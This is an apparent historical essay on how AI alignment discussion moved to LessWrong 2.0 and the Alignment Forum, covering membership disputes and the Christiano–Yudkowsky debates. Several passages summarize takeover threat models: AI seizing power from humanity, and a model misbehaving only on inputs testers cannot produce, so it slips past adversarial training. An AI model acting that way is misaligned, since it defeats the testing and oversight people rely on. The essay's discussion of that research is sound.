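Habryka's team eventually replaced the software instead of repairing it. A strategic overview of LessWrong 2.0 appeared on September 15, 2017, less than ten months after Salamon's essay, and within a week users were discussing their first impressions of the beta. New software alone was probably not enough. A commenter on Salamon's essay had predicted that discussion would pick up if and only if the best writers came back, because people go where the content is.

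Christiano's prize offer and Yudkowsky's criticism both appeared on the new LessWrong. Anyone could now read both men there and reply to them. But the site still covered every subject its users cared about, so a reader interested only in alignment had a lot to skip.

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018. Each week he summarized new research and often added his own opinion, so subscribers no longer had to check every site. Andreev had complained at Arbital that people rarely summarize debates, and Shah was now doing so weekly. The newsletter helped less with the arguments of the previous four years. Summaries could also mislead, as one that Shah posted under Yudkowsky's essay had done.

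Other people wrote guides to Christiano's plan. Ajeya Cotra summarized iterated amplification in a guest post on his blog in March 2018, and that October Christiano explained his views in a long interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. In August 2020 Richard Ngo posted a reading list of Christiano's work to the EA Forum. Eleven days later, four and a half years after Christiano published ALBA, Chi Nguyen posted another explanation of the plan there, with a title that called it only her own understanding.

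## The Alignment Forum: design, launch and membership, 2018 to 2021

LessWrong's new software solved only part of the problem, because many alignment researchers did not want to discuss technical questions in public. When the LessWrong team asked them about a new site, they agreed almost unanimously that they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because nearly all open forums were of such low quality. The team didn't want a closed forum either, because newcomers had become involved in alignment by reading technical discussions on LessWrong, and a private site would have ended that. The Alignment Forum was a compromise. It was a site for members, but every post and comment also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could reply.

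The people who ran MIRI's forum were also ready for a change, because their site had become difficult to maintain and served only one of several approaches to alignment, agent foundations. The two teams talked for several months about building a successor on LessWrong's software and opened a beta in July 2018.

### Fifty to a hundred people

At the full launch that October, the founders estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on alignment, which fits the figure of about 60 that Rice kept hearing. These people published on OpenAI's blog, the blog of DeepMind's safety team, Christiano's blog, MIRI's forum and LessWrong. The founders thought none of these sites suited a discussion among the whole group. Where discussion happened, writers couldn't tell what their readers already knew. Salamon had made much the same point about LessWrong's wider readership two years earlier.

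This was a little unfair to MIRI's forum, where Taylor, Christiano and Dai had argued at length and understood one another fairly well. But that forum excluded new developments in machine learning, the field of researchers who trained neural networks at DeepMind. The Alignment Forum was looser and let members post anything they would bring up with a colleague in their lab or at a research workshop.

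The founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have started a journal or a conference. They expected a forum to review research faster and more thoroughly. Votes give an author a quick verdict, but they don't show which step of a proof is wrong. Some years later, in *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, an administrator admitted that they hadn't had time to build a good review process, and suggested using LessWrong's review of older posts as a stopgap.

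The team also asked the people it had invited to the beta what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. They rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post on a site with one new post a day, from 1 (about once a year) to 4 (once every week or two) and 5 (a third of everything they saw). CHAI, in the table, is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

| Kind of post | Average rating |
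|---|---|
| New theoretical research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine learning research, typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and the reasons for pursuing one agenda or another | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations and summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Formal work with an uncertain connection to alignment | 3.5 |
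| Informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| General forecasts of AI progress | 2.2 |

Taylor's comparison of Christiano and MIRI belongs in the third row. These researchers wanted to read such arguments almost as often as they wanted new research.

Respondents also rated whether the link with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it didn't matter. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered this question, at least 17 of them chose exactly 3. So the link attracted some researchers and deterred hardly any, although people who strongly disliked LessWrong may not have answered the survey.

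### The end of MIRI's forum

The Forum left beta on October 29, 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that it would replace MIRI's forum, which the teams would shut down over the following weeks. They imported all its content and redirected links to old posts to their copies on the new site. (Habryka wrote that the old forum was two years old, but it was nearly four.) The team thanked Eric Rogstad, who had left Arbital the year before, among others for their support.

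Forwarding the old addresses mattered for the fourth condition of a working reply, that third parties can find both the argument and the answer. Links to Taylor's post also led to the long comments by Christiano and Dai below it. Without forwarding, readers who followed those links would have reached an error page.

The import combined only two of the four public sites. Yudkowsky's pages stayed on Arbital until 2025, and Christiano kept his blog.

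For people who wrote mathematics, the new site was at first worse than MIRI's forum. On the old forum, they could write a post in another program, with the formulas in LaTeX (the usual notation for typesetting mathematics), and paste it in. An early beta user found that this no longer worked. Formulas containing only definitions became invisible, and the user couldn't edit them. Copied formulas stayed linked to the originals, so changing one altered the other, which the user discovered only after saving. "This one made me doubt my sanity," the user wrote. By the launch, the developers had added LaTeX to a plain-text editor, and authors could paste again.

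### Three courses of reading

Habryka wanted the Forum to make it easier to start doing alignment research, so the team had arranged three introductory sequences of posts. *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, wrote and compiled *Value Learning*. Christiano contributed *Iterated Amplification*, about the plan that Yudkowsky had criticized in May. Newcomers could now read about MIRI's approach and Christiano's on one site, each explained by its proponents.

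Christiano had written much of his sequence years before. The contents page of Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018) lists 23 posts, 21 of them his own. At least six of the 23 had an earlier life:

- A 2014 document became the post on the "steering problem".
- His essay on HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, dates from January 2016. Yudkowsky had suggested the name, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".
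- His case for working on "prosaic" AI, built without new ideas about how intelligence works, dates from November 2016.
- His outline of the whole scheme dates from March 2017.
- Cotra's summary appeared on his blog in March 2018.
- His definition of alignment dates from April 2018.

The real number is probably higher, because several other posts cover ideas he had already written about on the blog, such as approval-directed agents.

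The sequence mainly added a reading order. In his *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano recommended the sequence to readers who wanted "something more structured than ai-alignment.com", his blog. He explained what each part did and which parts readers could skip, and warned anyone bored by the later sections that it was "probably not going to get any better". The team had expected to publish a post a day from the three sequences for six to eight weeks. Christiano's last post was due on February 8, 2019, almost fifteen weeks after the launch.

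The post on the steering problem is a good example of what readers gained. Christiano (2018), in *The Steering Problem*, supposes that engineers have a machine with human-level abilities, such as predicting and planning, and asks whether they could use it to write a program as useful as a human who had the same abilities and wanted to help. He takes the case of an AI that runs an academic conference:

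- The engineers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the full list would be very long and perhaps impossible to write.
- They could have the AI imitate successful organizers. It would never do better than they did, and would probably do worse unless someone explained what mattered and why.
- They could have it maximize the participants' satisfaction. A thorough evaluation would be expensive, and a superficial one would produce a conference that did well only on superficial measures.

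Christiano makes "useful" more precise by comparing a program to an imagined person called Hugh. A program is at least as useful as Hugh for some task if any project that employs him for it could switch to the program without using much more time, money or labor, or causing much more harm. A theorist can try to prove or refute that a program meets this definition.

Before 2018, a reader might have come across *The steering problem* in the original document or in Arbital's copy. Christiano had also announced the essay in a short post with the same title, which probably came to the new site with MIRI's forum. The announcement contains some things that he left out of the 2018 version. He wrote that thinking about the problem had made him more optimistic about AI safety, and he called it "very improbable" that deep learning architectures could produce human-level AI. By November 2016 he thought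 there was a reasonable chance, more than 10%, that people would build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas. Someone who reads both versions can see his expectations change, but a newcomer who finds one has little reason to look for another with the same title.

One reader commented under *The Steering Problem* that, for the first time, they felt they understood the motivation for Christiano's research. Another had read much of the sequence twice and still couldn't see why the post was included. *The Steering Problem* asks how to use abilities a machine already has, while most of the sequence is about training a machine from the beginning. The first reader replied that many people had been confused about Christiano's motives for a long time, and that far more of them understood the basics now than three years earlier, thanks to the sequence, other people's guides and some of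 Christiano's later posts. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the sequence helped even though most of its ideas had been public for years.

The forum's list of introductory reading also went out of date. By 2021 the team recommended the original three sequences and one by Richard Ngo. A reader who became interested in alignment late that year started with an illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, and found it a confusing introduction. Someone else noticed that the list had nothing on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. An administrator agreed that the team should update the list and offered to use any paragraph someone sent in.

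The posts in Christiano's sequence drew very uneven discussion on the Forum. The sequence's contents page lists 147 comments, 73 of them on the post about the definition of alignment. Half of the other posts have one comment or none. Some readers replied on LessWrong instead, where the post on capability amplification has eight comments, compared with one on the Forum.

### How an outsider's comment reached the Forum

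The difference exists because the software copies everything from the Forum to LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong post or comment reaches the Forum only if somebody promotes it. Administrators did this during the beta, and any member could do it from the launch onward.

Marta, the statistician with no contacts in Berkeley, would have had a much easier time in November 2018 than in 2015. If she found a false assumption in a Forum post, this is what would happen:

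1. She opens a LessWrong account and comments under the LessWrong copy of the post. Her comment is public immediately, and anyone on the site can answer it or vote on it.
2. A Forum member thinks the comment deserves his colleagues' attention and promotes it. It now appears on both sites, and Marta can reply to members who respond to it.
3. She can also vote on the Forum and earn karma from its members, although she isn't a member herself.
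4. If members promote her contributions often and give them enough karma, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member. They decide whether to invite her.

LessWrong served as a public page for unvetted contributions, something MIRI's forum had lacked. Unlike under MIRI's two-Like rule, a member who thought a non-member's comment was wrong could now explain why without endorsing it first, and the public could read both the comment and the reply.

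The weak point was promotion, because if nobody promoted Marta's objection, the post would look unanswered to a researcher who read only the Forum. During the beta, a user asked whether authors would be notified of replies on LessWrong or would mostly ignore them. The team was still working out what to do. Authors had told it that they wanted the LessWrong comments to be easier to find.

Even members' comments could be missing from the Forum. One member who used GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong, had to remember to go back to each comment and move it to the Forum by hand. Another author, who was not a full member, complained that promotion to the Forum seemed haphazard and that visitors to the author's profile there might draw the wrong conclusions from what had been promoted. The author asked for an explanation of how the choices were made, for more control over them,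 or for all the promotions to be undone.

A few members did almost all the promoting. One member was surprised when an administrator later described members as curators, because this member had occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post. Marta's chances would therefore have depended on whether one of the few active promoters happened to read her comment.

### Two scores

Each post and comment had two karma scores. The Forum showed only the score from its own members' votes, while LessWrong showed that score beside a larger one that combined votes from both sites. The Greek letter omega marked the members' score. When the team announced the beta, a LessWrong user objected that the system made the site's ranking of people even more explicit, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us".

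The team wanted a separate score to show more accurately what technical researchers thought. This seems reasonable for a subject where many of LessWrong's voters couldn't check the mathematics. Readers who see both scores can also notice when the researchers disagree with everyone else, which might lead them to look again at an unpopular comment. However, other contributors could see every day that their votes counted for less. Another user hoped that everyone would one day be able to choose a group of people and view LessWrong through that group's votes, which would make the Forum one filter among many.

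### What the researchers predicted and what they wrote

The 34 survey respondents also predicted how much they would write. Their predictions added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about one post every five weeks and one comment every eleven days per person. The team promised, with a winking face, to report in a year on how accurate the predictions were.

In August 2021 the team published some totals in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). Several hundred researchers had by then contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. Roughly 1,020 days had passed since the launch, so the comparison looks like this:

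| | Predicted per day | Prediction over 1,020 days | Reported total | Reported per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 0.99 | about 1,010 | about 2,000 | about 2.0 |
| Comments | 3.2 | about 3,260 | about 9,000 | about 8.8 |

The reported rates of posts and comments were higher than the researchers had predicted, but the prediction covered only the 34 people who answered, and the Forum had 50 to 100 members. If every member had written as much as the respondents predicted for themselves, there would have been 1.5 to 2.9 posts and 4.7 to 9.4 comments a day. Both reported rates fall within those ranges.

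The totals may also include material not written for the Forum. The team had imported the posts from MIRI's forum, some of them four years old, and copied over several LessWrong posts for the beta. Members had been promoting other people's work ever since. The Forum had at most 100 members, so the "several hundred" contributors must have included non-members. The posting rate would fall to the original prediction only if about half of the 2,000 posts were imported or promoted, and the team didn't publish a breakdown.

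Even so, the Forum had avoided Arbital's fate. An administrator thought this was because of its link with LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed, the administrator believed, because it is hard to get people to check another site regularly. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong.

### A researcher who couldn't get an answer

In August 2020 Peter Hase, a doctoral student researching interpretability, began a review of about 70 papers in the field. Owen Shen, who was already a Forum member, joined him. Hase describes his own attempts to become a member in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021).

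Hase applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In December Shen asked a moderator on his behalf, and the moderator suggested publishing the review on LessWrong so that someone could promote it to the Forum. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Forum himself. Hase applied a third time and again got no reply. The following April, a week before the review came out, he learned that people mostly became members by writing on LessWrong until the moderators invited them.

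Shen then had to correct the typos and answer the Forum's comments alone, because the site listed Hase as a coauthor but didn't let him reply there. When Shen asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said they would not make Hase a member. The exchange also revealed that nobody was responsible for admitting people. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and was too busy to look into it for a few weeks.

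Hase objected that applicants couldn't find out what the standard was, and that he had needed a personal connection to get any answer, though he didn't mind the standard being high. He also worried about the field's reputation. By his account, people applying for professorships avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because it would keep them from getting an offer, and he expected other AI researchers to take the subject even less seriously if they learned that its main forum was closed to them. He hadn't wanted his review to appear only on LessWrong, because his academic readers would think of that as a site about rationality.

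An administrator apologized and explained that the team kept applications as information for the next time it invited people, rather than processing them in the usual sense. The application form warned that the team accepted very few members and recommended LessWrong instead, but Hase had still expected a reply. The administrator also explained that being a member was "more similar to being a curator, instead of an author", because any member could promote anything to the Forum. Most people with posts on the Forum were not members. Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and thought the website should explain it clearly.

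Hase asked whether his own record was good enough. The administrator replied that the team had considered it and thought it wasn't yet, and that he would need more papers of high relevance or really great references. But the administrator conceded that the team hadn't followed the interpretability literature closely and might have a blind spot there, and that turning him down might later look "really silly".

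Other applicants were puzzled too. Someone asked in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* for more detail about what the moderators were looking for, so that people could work toward it. When one new member asked why they had been approved, a moderator said that people usually got in by writing good LessWrong comments that reached the Forum, attending certain events, or being "someone whose name I recognize" from alignment work. MIRI's forum had also favored people its administrators already knew, but Hase could still have debated everyone on LessWrong.

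### Whether the Forum was closed

Much of the discussion under Hase's complaint was about the word "closed". The administrator compared the Forum with academic journals, which usually don't let readers comment, and thought the Forum had made the field's discussion much more public. Hase pointed out that anyone may submit a paper to a journal or conference. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than his review onto the Forum.

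Shah suggested that they stop using the word. He thought the Forum had obviously made alignment discussion easier for the public to read. After following the exchange, he also believed that outsiders could contribute to it more easily than to academic venues. He hadn't thought so before because he hadn't realized that posting on LessWrong was a way of submitting to the Forum. Shah had compiled one of the Forum's three opening sequences, and if he hadn't understood the system, a visitor from another field was unlikely to.

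The site's comment box added to the confusion. Visitors who weren't logged in could write a comment and press submit, but the site then asked them to log in, and the box disappeared along with their comment. The administrator called this a bug and promised to fix both it and the bug that had kept Hase from answering comments on his own review.

Hase proposed trial memberships, or a separate channel on the Forum for newcomers. The administrator thought trials would do more harm than good because people hate to lose something they have already had, and had felt this after internships that were never likely to lead to a job. The administrator also thought that with a submission queue, someone might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning that it had been rejected, and that explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. Hase answered that even a one-sentence explanation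 was better than none, provided that people knew in advance how much to expect.

Someone who had helped design the Forum found the complaint persuasive. The designers had set a high standard for membership, which made the standard hard to describe, and had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. "Obviously this is not working very well at all," this person wrote, but they still worried that an open forum might fill up with poor comments, and that closing it again would be much harder than opening it.

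By August 2021 the team had changed the rules to let non-members submit posts and comments on the Forum itself, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*. Each submission appeared immediately on LessWrong, where its author could get responses while the team decided whether to accept it for the Forum. The team would decide within three days and give anyone it turned down an explanation of at least one sentence.

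Membership remained as hard to get as before. There were still 50 to 100 members, and the team told professional alignment researchers that even "really great work" might not be enough to get in. Several existing members would probably have to be excited about the work first. Everyone else would have to go through the queue.

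## The same disagreement on a shared site, 2019 to 2026

AI Impacts interviewed Christiano on August 13, 2019, about six months after his sequence was complete. His case was now in one place, on a forum that MIRI's researchers used, so the interview is an early sign of whether the debate had sped up.

The disagreement had already shifted a little. Christiano thought MIRI had "given a lot of ground in the last four years" on outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective, though the Forum had existed for less than one of those years. He also said that MIRI hadn't really engaged with even the clearest version of his plan from two years before, and he partly blamed himself for not explaining it better.

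The two sides were still far apart on other questions. Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse on average. He called the figure made up and expected it to be lower than anyone's at MIRI. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, while MIRI put the chance close to zero. He still thought most clean problems are either impossible or solvable within a hundred years, so he learned little from a few failed attempts.

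They disagreed in the same way about adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them. Both sides knew that a model might misbehave only on an input that is easy to recognize but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Testers can't produce that input, so they never see the bad behavior. Christiano thought researchers might get around this by looking inside the model, or by asking testers only to show that it could conceivably go wrong. By his account, MIRI answered "Definitely not", because it thought these fixes missed the essence of the problem. He asked how MIRI knew what the essence was when hardly anyone had proposed a solution that could fail.

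The interview also contains an early version of an argument that recurred for years. MIRI often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced people who use contraception. Christiano preferred to compare it to animal breeding. He thought breeders who wanted a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than a human might well succeed. By his account, MIRI replied that nobody could breed an animal that would stay friendly after a radical change in its intelligence or situation. Christiano didn't see why anyone would need to, since the first animal could help breed a slightly smarter one, and so on. He said the two sides hadn't made progress on this disagreement.

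### A debate by private chat

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" argued that AI would transform the world gradually. Yudkowsky could have replied on LessWrong at any time, but he went through the essay live in a private chat more than three years later, on September 14, 2021, and then argued with Christiano about it.

MIRI put transcripts of the chats on its blog, and they also appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The other participants included Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo, Nate Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy. Publishing private talk in full was a sensible compromise, because the participants could clear up a misunderstanding in minutes and students elsewhere could read discussions they would once have missed.

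Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, airplanes or solar panels. If a technology is worth a lot of money, many people will work on it, and giant jumps are rare when many people work on something and progress is steady. He therefore expected the last steps toward very powerful AI to take place in a crowded industry, where people could see the trend.

Yudkowsky thought general intelligence starts working once enough pieces come together, and produces little of value until there is a lot of it. He asked Christiano to imagine a prehistoric investor who cared only about speed. The investor would put money into cheetahs, because humans were slower until they were clever enough to build vehicles. Likewise, an AI might look like a poor investment until shortly before it took over the world.

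Christiano and Yudkowsky took about fifteen minutes to agree on what the cheetahs stood for. Christiano then said he cared mainly about when AIs could replace the people who design robots, not when they would become better robots. He expected that to happen years before any AI could take over, because a mediocre AI researcher would already be extremely valuable. Yudkowsky thought that by the time an AI could do that job, the world would be about to end or would already have ended. This looks like a crux, and Christiano said that all of their disagreement was there. But Yudkowsky wanted to talk about AIs running as robots, and they moved on to whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant.

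### Ten years ahead of schedule

They also argued about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky thought it should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980. By his figures, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, roughly what the trend predicted. A later version gained about eight more stones, which he thought put DeepMind five or six years ahead of the trend.

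Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen stones as the measure after the event because they made progress look smooth. He preferred Elo, a rating based on the results of games. Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014 and then redid the calculation in Elo. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year. The new one was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which at that rate is 16 years of progress in roughly five. After some adjustments, he settled on ten years ahead of the trend.

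He had nearly doubled his estimate in Yudkowsky's favor, but this barely affected the argument. Few people had worked on Go before DeepMind put serious engineering into it, so Christiano found a jump there unremarkable. Yudkowsky could accept the same facts about AlphaGo and draw the opposite conclusion, because he thought the field that produced dangerous AI might be just as neglected.

On November 3, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He said this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for modern AI, since an earlier program, MuZero, had trained on 200 million frames. But the two programs hadn't played equally well, and the writer Gwern estimated that efficiency had really improved about fourfold. Christiano replied that methods for this task had already improved perhaps fourfold one year and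 twofold the next.

The chat continued as if nothing had changed until Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn the claim. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have paused, and that a fourfold gain in two years didn't challenge Christiano's view at all. DeepMind then published similar results, which suggested that outsiders hadn't overtaken it after all. On November 26, Yudkowsky told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point." The question was small, but it reached the highest grade of resolution in just over three weeks, which took a specific claim, a number and a third person who noticed that the number mattered.

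### The search for a bet

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose, preferably about AI. Yudkowsky had trouble naming an event that Christiano would have strong opinions about, and he himself thought most of the future was hard to predict. They looked for a bet on machine translation, self-driving cars and the economy.

Yudkowsky listed some outcomes he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he thought nobody would spend that much on a model until after people had faced the danger from unaligned AI. He was willing to bet that at some point before the world ended, the world economy would double within four years. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the end was near, so the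 winnings would be of little use to him.

They found one usable bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal under the contest's conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability would gain credit according to the ratio of the two numbers, measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favor:

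| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who gains | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | Christiano | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits |

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate and no crowded industry to watch. He was also uneasy that many deep learning researchers would side with Yudkowsky, because a win would then be weak evidence for Yudkowsky's own theory.

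Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Only Google had officially entered, and the IMO certified its result. A commenter under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Another commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

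The result was also less informative than it sounds. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the two systems solved the same five of the six problems, none harder than problems AI could already solve, and both failed to solve the sixth, which was much harder. Christiano had separately given a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. That forecast held up better in 2025 than his 8% for a gold medal.

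### What readers made of the transcripts

Readers had asked for years to see these two men argue in public, but some struggled with the result. For anyone who had found the chat transcripts long and difficult, one reader on the EA Forum recommended an exchange between the two in the LessWrong comments as "crisp, substantive and comparatively readable". Written comments were apparently easier for outsiders to follow than the chat.

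Another reader ran a poll under the first debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, asking people where they stood before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (with Christiano) to 9 (with Yudkowsky). Among 35 responses, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

This doesn't show that Yudkowsky had the better arguments. The debate was the third post in a long series, so people who disliked his approach might have stopped reading earlier. Someone pointed out that he had made most of the arguments, while Christiano was describing their views to find a bet. One respondent hadn't changed their mind because the post had confused them too much to state Yudkowsky's model or how it differed from Christiano's. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to refute. Several had expected a more careful rebuttal of "Takeoff Speeds".

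The series ended with an open discussion on February 28, 2022. Bensinger (2022) introduced it on the Forum in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, and it drew 199 comments. Vaniver began by quoting Ngo, who thought that more debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements about abstract reasoning. Ngo suggested that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive his conclusions and explain them in new ways. Christiano blamed moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky thought and larger ones in how they communicated. He said they differed in their skills, their tastes and the standards they thought a discussion should meet.

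Vaniver and Shah then tried to clarify one of these differences. Yudkowsky had claimed that a consistent story about how an AI works is always less hopeful than a wish list of features that nobody has checked for consistency. Vaniver gave the example that half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats these as independent features will conclude that a quarter of numbers are both, although none are. Shah answered that the mistake can also go the other way. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so multiplying suggests that one in eight is both, when in fact one in four is.

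Vaniver thought the first kind of mistake mattered more when people are searching for a solution, because an impossible combination of features can look like a promising plan. Shah accepted that searching through many plans could cause this error, but denied that he was reasoning that way. They had turned a vague difference in outlook into a question about arithmetic, but still disagreed about whether it applied to Shah's reasoning.

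### Two lists in 2022

Later in 2022, Yudkowsky, one of the field's most prolific writers, published a list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. LessWrong 2.0 and the Forum had been open for years, but he still found it very hard to put his whole case in one place. He explained that he had failed several times to write a well-organized version and had settled for "a poorly organized list of individual rants".

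The list's central argument is that engineers can train an AI safely only while it is too weak to kill them. Its good behavior then has to carry over to a much more capable system, and if it doesn't, nobody gets to try again. Sticking to weak systems won't help, because another developer will build a dangerous one soon afterward. Somebody would therefore have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else, for example by destroying the world's AI chips. He gave this example only to indicate how powerful the AI would need to be, and said he didn't recommend it. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

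Christiano answered Yudkowsky's post with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written in "the same rambling style". It starts with 19 agreements, by his count. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, that such systems might arrive soon, and that the world's response might be useless even if everyone recognized the danger. Taylor had found similar shared fears five years earlier, but now Christiano listed them himself. Some readers were surprised by how much he and Yudkowsky agreed.

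In the comments, Christiano put the chance of humans losing control through misaligned AI at about 20%, while Yudkowsky seemed closer to certain that it would happen. One commenter, who had expected Christiano to say anything from 30% to 90%, was reassured by the lower figure.

Several of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky were about what people could learn and do before the last, dangerous step. He thought Yudkowsky tended to treat "we have to get it right on the first critical try" as if it meant "we can't learn anything from experiments before then". Christiano expected AI systems to help with alignment research well before they could overpower anyone. Yudkowsky doubted that humans could safely use such help, because he thought they couldn't tell good research from bad. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

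In response, one commenter pointed out that mathematicians had accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years. Another argued that outsiders checking expert work need to know which questions to ask, and that knowing this is most of the expertise. A third thought that disagreement about how useful AI would be before it became catastrophically dangerous explained many of the other disagreements too. This is close to the point about robot designers that Christiano had singled out in the chat. Two different lines of argument led to similar points, which is fairly good evidence of a crux, but it would count as the middle grade of resolution only if Yudkowsky agreed.

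Another exchange under Christiano's post was about why some people kept their criticism to themselves. A researcher said he had privately written his own list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and that much of it matched Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. Another user told Yudkowsky that his angry posts had taught people to keep quiet by making it clear that he thought their work was useless. Someone else thought most people stayed quiet for ordinary reasons, such as feeling that they were still learning. In 2017, Dai had worried about unwritten criticisms of Christiano's plan, and five years later some people still didn't want to post criticism, even though anyone could do so on LessWrong.

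*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* was written for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. It treats the two men as representatives of opposite sides, which had no agreed names, in an "ongoing" debate.

### The breeding objection and the 2025 book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Its fourth chapter relies on the comparison with evolution. For example, humans evolved to like sugar, which is full of energy, and then invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will similarly end up wanting something its developers never intended.

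Christiano had repeated his breeding argument in his 2022 post, where he called evolution a fairly weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape how they train an AI. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept breeding people for friendliness, he thought, the process might not fail until it had gone far beyond current human abilities. A reader quoted this in a LessWrong discussion of the book and wrote that if it was right, it was a huge blow to the book's argument. The reader had looked for MIRI's response, including in the additional material for chapter four, and found none.

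By 2019, MIRI's response to an earlier version of the argument was available only as Christiano's paraphrase, in the middle of a long interview on another site. Readers could easily have missed it, and a paraphrase was a weak substitute for a reply from MIRI itself.

A member of MIRI's staff saw the complaint in a work chat and replied. He warned that he wasn't a technical researcher, that as far as he knew neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen his argument, and that he imagined they would be lukewarm at best. He argued that selection works only on the features that somebody or something is checking. Tigers, for example, evolved to be hard for deer to see, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing stopped tigers from becoming bright orange. Dog breeders started with an animal they knew well and still produced pugs that struggle to breathe. AI developers start with something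 much stranger, and its behavior may look right in every test but go wrong in some way nobody thought to check.

The reader agreed that superintelligence was terrifying, but still objected to the idea that countless different AIs would pass the same tests, so nobody could know which one they would get. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, and experiments suggest that networks trained separately often learn similar things. He thought the danger was choosing the wrong data, a problem that engineers could study. His opponents replied that nobody knew how to choose the right data, so the conclusion still held. He said the argument was bad even if its conclusion was true.

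A second person, who was also campaigning for limits on AI, wrote that he was getting diminishing returns from debates among insiders. He mostly wanted to reach policymakers and the public, and convincing Christiano was probably not one of his main goals. That is reasonable for someone who expects a catastrophe and has limited time, but it means a good objection on a shared forum may go unanswered because the people who could answer it are busy elsewhere.

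In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", so they responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The philosopher Will MacAskill also criticized the book's comparison with evolution, and a LessWrong user replied that he had summarized the chapter inaccurately.

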